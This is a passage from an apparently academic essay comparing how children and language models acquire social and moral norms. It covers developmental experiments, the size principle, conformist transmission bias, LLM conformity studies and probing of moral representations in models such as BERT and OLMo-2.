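The best-known evidence on early norms comes from two studies of two- and three-year-olds in *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008). An experimenter showed each child how to play a simple game, then played it with them for a while. Next, a puppet, controlled by a second experimenter, asked to join in and made a move that was a mistake in the game. In a control condition, the puppet made the same move in a context where it was not a mistake.

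Three-year-olds protested at the puppet's mistake, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" The control condition is meant to rule out that children simply dislike the movement. Because the mistake did the children no harm, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) suggest that such protests may show children identifying with their culture's norms, beyond any wish to please adults or avoid punishment. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) add that even two- and three-year-olds understand the rules of a game as "agent-neutral", meaning that the rules apply to anyone who plays.

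In later experiments, children received less instruction and still protested. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, adults showed children new actions without saying anything like "this is the way it goes", and the children still treated the actions as having a right and a wrong way. In 2019, Schmidt and colleagues reported protest from children as young as 18 months.

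Heyes thinks general-purpose learning can explain all this. In her account, the child finds it unpleasant when the puppet does something unexpected, and tries to bring back the familiar sequence. By this age many children have discovered that "No!" and "Stop!" are "pushy words" that change what other people do. She finds it implausible that the children are applying a norm of their group, because in some of these experiments they have seen only one adult perform the action, and only once, with no sign that anyone else does it or approves of it.

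The control condition in the 2008 studies doesn't settle the matter. It shows that the children's reaction depends on context, but so does familiarity, since a move can be normal in one game and surprising in another. Heyes proposes experiments on which the two explanations disagree:

| Change to the experiment | Prediction if general-purpose learning is responsible | Prediction if norm-specific processes are responsible |
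|---|---|---|
| Make the puppet's "wrong" action as familiar as the "right" one | Children protest less | Little change |
| Reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does | Children protest when the puppet copies the adult | Little change |
| Reward children for copying outsiders, or people who seem careless | Children soon learn to copy them | Children learn this with difficulty or not at all |

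When she wrote, nobody had carried out dedicated experiments of this kind, so the protests are compatible with both accounts.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules of games are not norms in the relevant sense, because they define the activity. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, whereas a host who sends a guest away hungry is still a host, though a bad one. A child who corrects the puppet may therefore mean "that isn't the game" rather than "you shouldn't do that".

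Heyes asks for more demanding tests because of doubts about a famous 2007 experiment. Infants of 6 to 10 months watched a shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants more often reached for the helpful shape, and many psychologists concluded that babies evaluate others morally. Five years later, another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill when it was helped, so the infants might have just liked the bouncing. In her 2019 article, Heyes reports that only 37 percent of experiments by other researchers had found the preference.

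### Children in different societies

Children's behaviour comes to resemble that of the adults around them, as we would expect if they learn the content of norms from other people. Henrich and colleagues used economic games to study cooperation and fairness in 15 small-scale societies. Sripada and Stich report that the societies differed considerably, and that much of the variation among adults was already present by age nine. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared the moral norms of children and adults in Hyde Park, a neighbourhood of Chicago, and Bhubaneswar in India, and found that most of the differences between the two communities were in place by age seven.

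Sripada and Stich take this reliable timetable as a sign of inborn machinery. No society has many children who fail to learn its prevailing norms. But a seven-year-old has had years of reward, correction and conversation, so general-purpose learning could also explain the timetable. Both accounts predict that children in Chicago and Bhubaneswar will learn different norms, so finding this difference doesn't favor either account.

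A better test is whether culture also affects *how* children think about norms and when they become able to, as Heyes's account predicts. She points to a study of indirect reciprocity, which means being more willing to help people you have seen helping others. Children in China showed it at three, and children in Germany at five. She also cites a classic test of whether children understand that another person can have a false belief. Children in the United States usually pass it at four or five, but on Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38 percent of 12- to 14-year-olds failed. In her account, children build explicit norms partly by thinking about what others believe and expect.

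These findings favour Heyes, though not decisively. A test designed for American children may be a poor measure of what children elsewhere understand. An inborn ability can also develop earlier in one environment than in another, as puberty does.

### Two dissenting views

In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews say they think much of this debate mistakenly assumes that a single system or process lies behind all the ways people follow norms. One person may queue out of habit, pay taxes for fear of a fine, and keep a promise out of conviction. If these involve different processes, asking what "the" mechanism of norms is will give a misleading answer. The objection applies most strongly to Sripada and Stich, who propose a single system. Heyes already allows for several processes and leaves open whether they work together as a system or piecemeal.

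Pluralism complicates the question of whether a language model acquires norms "as people do". People may acquire norms in several ways, and a model could resemble them in one way but not another.

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argues that children can work out moral rules from what happens to people, without having to take them over from adults. A child who has been hit knows that it hurts, and so can conclude that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it. Calling the teacher by her first name, by contrast, is wrong only if the school has a rule against it. Children begin to distinguish between kinds of social rule between about three and five years of age, but researchers dispute whether this reveals a separate moral category. Stich and Daniel Kelly have argued that the experiments fail to show one, and Heyes lists Turiel among those who think people inherit the disposition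 to draw the distinction. If Turiel is right, part of morality comes from experiences such as being hurt, which a model can read about but does not have during pretraining.

### A learner with nothing made for norms

Sripada and Stich's account gives reason to doubt that pretraining gives a language model norms in the fullest sense. A general-purpose learner that reads enough text might well work out which rules a community follows, and so acquire something like the contents of the norm database. But in their account, a rule affects conduct because a second inborn mechanism attaches a motive to it. A language model has no such mechanism, so its database would be more like an anthropologist's notes on a community's rules. The motive would have to come from some other source, which the theory doesn't rule out because it is about how human beings work.

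If Heyes is right that children need no inborn machinery made for norms, a language model's lack of it is no objection to the comparison. In her account, children build their explicit understanding of norms largely from what people say about right and wrong, and a pretraining corpus contains vast quantities of such commentary. Morris and Cushman (2018) also lend the comparison some support. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, they fit a variety of theories about why people comply with norms into the framework of reinforcement learning, which developers also use in post-training.

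But the general-purpose learning in Heyes's account involves much more than prediction. She thinks that evolution made human babies more attentive to faces and voices than their primate ancestors were, and more sensitive to social rewards. This "starter kit" isn't specific to norms, but without it a hug would teach a toddler much less. Prediction also works differently in children and language models. A child finds surprising behaviour unpleasant and reacts against whoever is responsible, trying to change them, while a surprising word in the corpus only changes the model.

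Children and language models also learn norms in a different order. Children comply with norms and enforce them before they can talk about them. Heyes thinks this practice gives the talk its meaning. In her view, a rule about helping makes sense to a child partly because it explains why the child sometimes helps unwillingly and feels uneasy after failing to help. A child with no such habits, she writes, would "struggle to get the message" about what others expect. A model in pretraining is in roughly this position, because it learns from a huge amount of commentary but has no conduct of its own for the commentary to explain.

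Even people can comply with a norm without being more inclined to enforce it. Those who have lived under institutions that punish stinginess give more in economic games, but they are no more inclined to punish stingy players. Heyes takes this to suggest that the institutions trained a habit of giving without producing a belief that giving is right. She also notes that much of what people say about right and wrong justifies their behaviour after the fact. A language model could have the opposite imbalance, commenting on norms extremely well but having little tendency to comply with them.

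Post-training does add rewards, which are closer to the smiles and hugs in Heyes's account. But the model receives them only after it has learned to produce the commentary, which is roughly the reverse of the order in a child's development. Her theory gives a reason to think the order matters for children, but we can't infer from it whether the order matters for a machine.

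## Inferring rules and choosing whom to copy

A child raised among hospitable people has to use a limited number of scoldings and compliments to work out what hospitality requires. When those people disagree, the child also has to decide whom to copy. Researchers have described both tasks mathematically, so we can check whether a model that learns to predict text does anything similar.

### The size principle

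In *Rational rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people learn many features of moral rules by general-purpose statistical reasoning. The learner compares several candidate rules and works out how probable the examples would be under each. Suppose the examples are a random selection of the things a rule forbids. If the rule forbids many kinds of conduct, each particular kind has only a small chance of turning up. The probability of n independent examples that all fit the rule is:

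probability of the examples = (1 / size of the rule)^n

This is the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates it with dice. A friend picks one of several dice, with between six and ten sides, and rolls it 12 times, always getting a number below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is the best guess because a ten-sided one would probably have produced some higher numbers.

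Suppose a child hears adults object when someone takes another person's toys, food or clothes. A narrow rule might forbid taking toys, food, clothes or money, which makes four kinds of violation. A wide rule might also forbid standing by while somebody else takes them, which makes eight. All three examples fit both rules. Their probability is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the wide one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. A child who began with no preference should be about 89 percent confident in it. A fourth example of taking would raise the ratio to 16 to 1, but one scolding for standing by would rule out the narrow rule.

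Nichols uses this reasoning to explain why many moral rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, offers this explanation as an alternative to theories that trace such distinctions to emotion or to an inborn moral grammar. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about that work, people who saw examples of someone causing an outcome applied the rule to other actions, but not to failures to prevent the outcome.

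The size principle can't explain all of this. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single example was enough for people to infer a rule about actions. In the case above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to concern actions because they have already learned that most rules do. An inborn expectation would have the same effect. May adds that a good theory must explain the many wide rules people learn, since much everyday wrongdoing consists of omissions, such as not paying a debt or forgetting a birthday.

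Something like the size principle also follows from the loss used in pretraining. Suppose a corpus reports the same three violations. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four kinds of violation has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, on each report, while one that spreads it evenly over eight kinds has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Over three reports the difference adds up to 2.08 nats, the logarithm of the same 8 to 1 ratio. Training therefore pushes a model toward the narrower pattern. But that pattern describes which violations people write about, and the rule itself may be wider.

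### An island with two groups

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers from the same group, each labelled "This is against the rule". Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

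If the four came from a group that makes up 20 percent of the island, a rule for that group alone is one-fifth the size of a rule for everybody. The size principle then favours the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80 percent of the island, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1.

| Share of the island in the group with the four violations | Probability that the rule covers everybody, for a learner with no initial preference | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
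|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but the adults applied the rule to outsiders far more often than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a preference for rules that cover everyone. That probably explains part of the result, but no single strength of preference fits all the answers. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, it would have to be about 240 to 1 in the first row and about 2 to 1 in the last. People seem to take group size into account much less than an ideal statistician would.

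A second study, with 120 children, found a change with age. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the smaller group in 33 percent of usable trials, compared with 18 percent when the violations came from the larger group. Most five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in both cases.

These results count against the idea that people need an inborn tribal bias to learn rules that apply only to some groups. Both groups wore ribbons at the same rate, so a bias triggered by group labels alone couldn't explain why group size mattered. Partington and colleagues don't rule out such biases in real life.

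### Why examples on the web are different

The participants had two advantages that a model pretrained on web text lacks. They could see the whole island, and someone they had reason to trust told them which inhabitants were breaking the rule.

The size principle relies on examples being a random sample of what the rule forbids, but writers choose incidents that will interest readers. News articles describe many bank robberies and few cases of people taking pens from the office. A learner who treated the reported thefts as a random sample would infer too narrow a rule against stealing.

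The formula also assumes that examples are independent, so it multiplies the evidence with each new one. If three posts retell one incident, together they should favour the narrow rule by 2 to 1, but a learner who counts them separately will arrive at 8 to 1. Filters can remove exact copies from a corpus but will miss many retellings in different words. Much web text also describes conduct without saying whether it was wrong. Because a corpus mixes many communities, two examples may also concern different rules.

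Children don't get random samples either. Adults correct what a child happens to do, and sometimes choose an example because it makes the rule clear. Such examples help the child learn the rule, whereas examples a journalist chooses to hold attention may mislead.

Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people treat consensus as evidence that a moral claim is true universally and not just relative to some group. May reports a comparison by Nichols, in which an Australian child believes that July is a winter month everywhere until people in films call it a summer month. Somebody on the web disputes almost every rule. A learner who gave every dissenter equal weight might conclude that hardly any rule is universal, so it matters whom the learner listens to.

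### Copying the majority

In the study of cultural evolution, a transmission bias is a tendency to copy some people or ideas more than others. People with a *conformist bias* copy common behaviour disproportionately often. Those with a *prestige bias* copy successful people with high social rank. A *content bias* is a preference for certain ideas because of what they are about, whoever holds them. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people remember information about norms better than other information about behaviour.

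Conformist learners copy the majority disproportionately, meaning that their chance of adopting its behaviour is higher than its share of the population. Suppose 60 percent of a village serves tea to guests and the rest serve coffee. A newcomer who copies one villager at random has a 60 percent chance of serving tea, and so has no conformist bias. A conformist newcomer's chance would be higher. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) gives the example of travellers who want a calm restaurant but walk past several decent ones and queue for the busiest.

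Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two pioneers of the field, expressed conformist bias in an equation:

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of people who follow a custom now, p′ is the share in the next generation, and D is the strength of the bias. One way to derive the equation is to assume each learner looks at three people chosen at random. If all three serve tea, so does the learner. If two do, an unbiased learner serves tea with probability 2/3, and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. The same adjustment applies to coffee when two of the three serve it.

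With p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, the added term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, so the share of tea-servers rises from 60 percent to 62.4 percent in one generation. After ten generations it would be about 97 percent. A custom that starts below 50 percent dies out in the same way.

Next-token prediction has no such term. As with the hungry guest, the loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions in the text, so if 60 percent of the relevant passages continue with "tea", the best prediction gives "tea" a probability of 0.6. This is frequency matching, which the equation gives when D is zero. The 60 percent is a share of passages, so a villager who writes a lot about coffee counts more than one who writes nothing.

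A model can still produce the majority's choice more often than it occurs in the text, because of a setting called temperature. Before turning scores into probabilities, the program divides them by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this changes nothing. At 0.5, it has the effect of squaring each probability and then rescaling so that they add up to 1:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69

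The model now writes "tea" 69 percent of the time. Learners who always followed the majority of the three people they saw would reach only 65 percent. But a user can restore the 60 percent by changing the temperature back, because the model hasn't learned to conform. The shift would last only if developers trained new models on the output. If they did this twice, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 each time, the share would rise to 84 percent and then 96 percent.

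### How models respond to other agents

When assistants are in use, they also copy from the text in their context, which is different from learning during pretraining. Some of this copying looks much like frequency matching. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a small public wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compared what agents wrote under 1,201 usernames with what they could have seen beforehand.

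If two in ten of the latest usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put it in theirs. Agents also copied wording, such as "deadline" or "horizon", roughly in proportion to its share on the page. Exact proportionality would give a slope of 1, and the slopes for different types of wording ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. Boyd and Richerson's equation with D = 0.5 gives a slope of 1.25 near the middle of the range. The agents' slopes were below 1 partly because the agents had habits of their own. For instance, 14 percent wrote "CONFIRMED" even when the page contained only the lower-case "confirmed".

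De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the main patterns without assuming any prestige bias. A page attracted newcomers through its visibility in the list of recent edits. Among similarly visible pages, one with fifty previous contributors attracted about as many newcomers as one with only a few. However, the agents were mostly choosing among equally good options, and the wiki doesn't record which pages they read.

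Laboratory studies more often test whether a model will give up a correct answer, following Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on people. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 6.7 percent. The size of the majority can matter too. In one set-up in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 69.9 percent of the time to a majority of six, but 32.6 percent to a majority of three.

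A conformist bias, in Boyd and Richerson's sense, is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the group would predict. Researchers call this result conformity, but it isn't evidence of that bias. When all seven peers agree, a model that only matched frequencies would copy them every time, so a rate of 13.3 percent is far less than proportional. A better test would use questions on which the model has no opinion, have six of ten peers agree, and check whether the model sides with them more than 60 percent of the time.

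The evidence is mixed on whether models' conformity depends on who the others are. Soffer and colleagues told some models that they belonged to a group, in one case just "Group Blue". Averaged over several ways of dividing the groups, conformity rose to 16.7 percent when the wrong answers came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they came from another. In the classic human study they used for comparison, the figures were 32 percent without groups, 58 percent with the person's own group and 8 percent with another group. Groups thus shifted the models' conformity in the same directions as people's, but favouritism toward their own group was much weaker.

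Models and people also differ in how they respond to an ally. In Asch's work, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. For the models, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4 percent.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested eight models and found that they followed a stated norm 80 to 88 percent of the time, whether a few people had mentioned it casually or executives had ordered it. This is only weak evidence against a prestige bias, because people may obey an executive's authority without admiring the executive. Conformity was also so high with the weakest signal that it had little room to rise.

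Psychologists distinguish following others because they may be right from following them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed tasks to separate the two and report that up to five of six models showed both patterns. This doesn't show that the models want acceptance, because they could be reproducing the behaviour of the many people in the corpus who give way to a group to gain it.

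### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters learns more from some documents than from others during training. A model might not do this even if it responds to a label in its prompt.

Researchers gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then trained the model further on definitions of these names, mixed with questions and answers such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition carried one of two random strings of letters, which stood for its source. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

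Next, they trained the model on definitions of new names, without any questions or anything else to show which definitions were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had carried the reliable signature. It had learned to take in more from one source than from the other, although nobody had designed the training to teach this.

The explanation may lie in how an update on one sentence affects predictions about others. After the first round of training, updates on definitions from the reliable source were closer in direction to updates on the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is only a partial explanation.

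In another version, the signatures were right only 95 percent of the time. The model then relied more on the signature than on whether a definition matched the answers it had seen.

The effect was small, though it grew with model size, and the training data were artificial. When the experimenters asked directly whom a new name stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third signature it had never seen, a result that remains unexplained. Nobody has yet shown the effect in ordinary pretraining, where signs of reliability are much less consistent.

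Even if it does occur there, it differs from prestige bias. A source becomes "reliable" by agreeing with the rest of the training text, so a popular conspiracy theory could make the sites that repeat it look trustworthy. Children can use other evidence, such as whether a teacher is successful or makes sacrifices for what they teach. The model would give most weight to sources that help it predict what other people write about right and wrong, whether or not those people are worth imitating.

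### What survives retelling

Content bias was the first of these biases to be tested in detail in a chatbot. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had a January 2023 version of ChatGPT shorten a story, shorten the result, and then shorten that result. The stories came from five earlier experiments in which people had passed them on in a similar way.

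ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept more negative events than positive ones, and more about an affair between a student and a professor than about the weather. The preference was strongest for threats and weakest for details that fitted gender stereotypes. In the test of threats, it had to pass on information to a friend who was thinking of buying running shoes. It tended to keep the warning that a strap could sprain an ankle and drop the remark that the fabric might smell. Putting the injury risk first may simply be good advice, so this test is weaker evidence of a bias than the stories are.

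Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the preferences to the training text. People have long preferred to repeat certain kinds of content, so their writing contains a lot of it. The details of the retellings also suggest that ChatGPT's bias arose differently from people's. In the human experiment on stereotypes, people early in the chain kept more of the details that broke the stereotype, and only those later in the chain kept more that fit it. ChatGPT preferred the stereotypical details from the first step.

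## What text records about norms and what models learn from it

People are selective about what they write down, as they are about what they retell, and they seldom think ordinary good behaviour is worth recording. Hardly anyone writes about a dinner because the host fed the guests. Pretraining can teach norms only if text contains them in some less direct form and a model can recover them by learning to predict that text.

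### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) define "reporting bias" as the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although American motorcyclists crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million.

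They give two reasons for this. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, which the philosopher Paul Grice considered a rule of good conversation. Writers also prefer subjects that interest people.

Text can indirectly convey what writers leave unstated. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "He didn't even offer us a drink" implies that hosts ought to offer one. A learner that only counted events in text would conclude that people are usually late, but the excuses that follow "I was late" are evidence against that conclusion.

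This works best for norms that people sometimes break and then complain about. Norms that people rarely break or discuss, such as how long to hold a stranger's gaze, probably leave much weaker traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme also think that people never state some basic knowledge because it is inborn or they learn it before they can talk. Their examples include the fact that people act to get food or pleasure and to avoid suffering.

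Text also contains more comments on behaviour than descriptions of the behaviour itself. A child at a dinner party can watch the host refill glasses all evening without anyone mentioning it, but a written account may describe only the guest who drank too much and what the others thought of him.

Even when people comment on norms, they often do so indirectly. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which tests how well models explain hate speech, notes that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interaction. It also reports that methods using all of a person's words predicted their moral concerns better than methods using only explicitly moral words. A model trained on full text therefore has more evidence of people's moral concerns than the explicitly moral words alone provide.

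Small models exaggerate reporting bias on simpler matters, such as the typical colours of objects, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models such as GPT-3 could overcome some of it. This may be harder for norms, because people disagree more about divorce, for example, than about the colour of bananas.

People who rely on language to learn about something have the same difficulty. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that blind people's beliefs about animals' colours match the inadequate information in what sighted people say. Reporting bias is thus a general problem with learning from language, and children largely avoid it because they can also watch what people do.

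### Moral words in conversations with young children

In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed about a million utterances from recorded conversations between English-speaking children aged 1 to 6 and their caretakers. They sorted moral language using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, people are born with a "first draft" of each.

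The researchers searched for about 2,000 moral words. Some of these words also have non-moral meanings, such as "fair" for a place with rides, so they had people judge 1,371 of the utterances and used those judgements to classify the rest automatically. At age one, more than 95 percent of the children's moral language concerned care and harm. Fairness and cheating made up over 10 percent by age six, and authority reached 5 percent by age five. Loyalty never exceeded 2 percent.

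These figures show which moral words children hear and use, and in what order, but they don't show that one-year-olds have moral views about care. One example of care language is "help Carrie wash dish", which may be only a description or a request.

Caretakers used words such as "must" and "should" much more often than children did. They also talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating. Children said "it's not fair" more often than they said something was fair.

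Caretakers often conveyed a norm without using any moral word, as in "sweetheart one's enough" or "Yes, you are going". A child reaching for a second biscuit easily understands "one's enough", but someone who reads only the transcript has to guess what "one" refers to and why it was enough.

Ramezani and colleagues also tested how much a computer could learn from this speech alone. They trained simple word representations on the conversations, then used them in classifiers that labelled tweets, Reddit comments and everyday social rules by the moral concern they expressed. The classifiers beat chance but did worse than versions using word representations trained on much more text. So even conversations between toddlers and their parents contain moral information that carries over to adult subjects. But the classifiers learned from examples that already had moral labels, so the experiment doesn't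 show that prediction alone would have distinguished moral from non-moral content.

### A moral direction in BERT

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can think of the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and ask whether descriptions of good and bad actions lie in different parts of that space.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral norms in BERT, an early model that learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the line along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. They then scored new phrases by their position along that line. "Killing people" scored −1.

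The scores correlated well with people's answers to the same questions, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people online, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The scores also depended somewhat on context, with "killing time" at 0.4 on the line.

The model also made strange errors. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, though nearly everyone approved of it. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing", but the online participants were strongly in favour of eating meat.

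The researchers also helped the method by choosing verbs that earlier work had found to be clearly good, clearly bad or neutral. When they used random verbs instead, the scores correlated moderately with human answers or not at all. BERT's activations contained information about what people approve of, but it wasn't prominent enough for every set of verbs to reveal it.

### Norms in 55 countries

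Agreeing with people that killing is wrong doesn't take much knowledge of any particular culture. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, set models the harder task of estimating how people in different countries judge acts such as divorce, abortion and casual sex. They gave the models prompts that named a country and an act, then compared the probabilities of favourable and unfavourable endings:

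moral score = ln [p(favourable ending) / p(unfavourable ending)]

For example, if a model continued "In Chile getting a divorce is" with "right" 2 percent of the time and "wrong" 4 percent of the time, the score would be ln 0.5, or −0.69, which leans toward disapproval. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five pairs of endings. They also asked GPT-3 multiple-choice questions and compared all the results with two international surveys.

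| Survey | GPT-2 Large, from probabilities | GPT-3, from probabilities | GPT-3, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (55 countries, 19 topics) | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Pew (40 countries, 8 topics) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

*Correlations between model scores and average survey answers.*

For comparison, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of less controversial acts when the prompt named no country. The models' scores thus reflected some of the variation in norms between countries, but they matched the norms most English speakers share much more closely. They were more accurate for rich Western countries than for others. Compared with people's own answers, GPT-3 also overestimated acceptance of wife-beating and political violence in non-Western countries and underestimated acceptance of homosexuality in rich Western ones.

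GPT-3's results are harder to interpret for two reasons. The model could reproduce sentences from the Pew website, so its training data evidently included the survey, though its estimates didn't match the published ones. The version used, text-davinci-002, had also undergone some post-training. GPT-2 is a base model, so it gives cleaner evidence about pretraining, and its correlations were lower.

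Later models have not clearly solved the problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' judgements of moral dilemmas in several languages with native speakers' moral values and found only sparse and inconsistent connections between the two.

### Finding concepts with a linear probe

Most recent studies look for moral concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers feed the model labelled sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels without changing the model.

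Suppose a layer had only two numbers for each sentence, and training gave the probe this rule:

score = 2 × first number − second number

with scores above 1 counting as moral content. If "She betrayed the woman" produced activations of 0.9 and 0.2, its score would be 1.6, so the probe would label it as moral content. If "She greeted the woman" produced 0.3 and 0.4, its score would be 0.2, so the probe would label it neutral. The researchers then test the probe on sentences it has not seen. Real probes work the same way with thousands of numbers, and their weights define a direction in the space of activations.

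A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, which is evidence that the model has the knowledge. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that it is motivated to use it to behave well.

### When moral concepts appear during pretraining

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied probes to 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, from the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. One set of sentence pairs differed in a single moral word, such as "betrayed" versus "greeted". In another set, the moral difference depended on context, so "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" was paired with a version in which she lied to humiliate him.

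Average accuracy passed 70 percent by step 1,000 on the single-word pairs and by about step 5,000 on the context pairs. But a probe might just learn which words go with which label, so Reblitz-Richardson also trained classifiers on only the words in each sentence, without their order or the model's activations. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Test | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from words alone |
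|---|---|---|
| Single-word pairs, step 36,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Context pairs, step 36,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Context pairs of a kind the probe had not trained on, finished model | 85% | 60% |

The last row is the best evidence that the model computes moral meaning from combinations of words. For instance, a probe trained on sentences about motives could still classify pairs in which a judge accepted a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

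Accuracy on this kind of test levelled off by about step 9,000. By then the model had been trained on roughly 19 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the finished model's total, but nearly 150 times as many words as a child takes in by age 18, on the estimate used earlier.

The probes may partly detect goodness in general rather than morality specifically. Words such as "protect" and "humiliate" differ in how pleasant they are as well as in how moral they are. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that base models' representations of moral goodness were correlated with their representations of good grammar and economic value.

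Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether stating norms outright helps. He took the model at step 1,000 and trained three copies further, one on repeated sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", another on fables and fairy tales, and the third on Darwin. Probes did about equally well on all three, but when he added random noise to the activations, accuracy collapsed soonest in the copy trained on the bare rules. Repetitive text seems to produce less robust representations than natural prose. The result doesn't show that moral stories teach morality especially well, since fables did no better than Darwin.

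### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is a direct way to see what pretraining contributes. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven such pairs, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the five moral foundations, they averaged a model's activations on scenarios about that foundation and subtracted its average activations on other scenarios. This gave a direction for each foundation, such as care or loyalty.

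They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along the matching direction. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation passed, but the test was lenient. Each combination only had to score above 0.55 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and the researchers used whichever layer separated the posts best.

Post-training made the care direction separate posts better in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure that pretraining has already built. Their comparison supports this for the ability to tell moral concerns apart.

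They also added one of the directions to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases across base and post-trained models, this raised or lowered the model's agreement with items about the corresponding moral foundation, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The directions therefore affect what models say about morality, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they affect how a model treats people.

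The researchers supplied the five categories, so finding five directions also doesn't show that models discovered five foundations by themselves. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), also by Reblitz-Richardson, describes six probes trained separately on base models, with liberty as the sixth foundation. The six directions differed but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For a matching set of non-moral concepts, the average was 0.013. The study didn't control for emotional content, so the overlap may reflect that more than morality.

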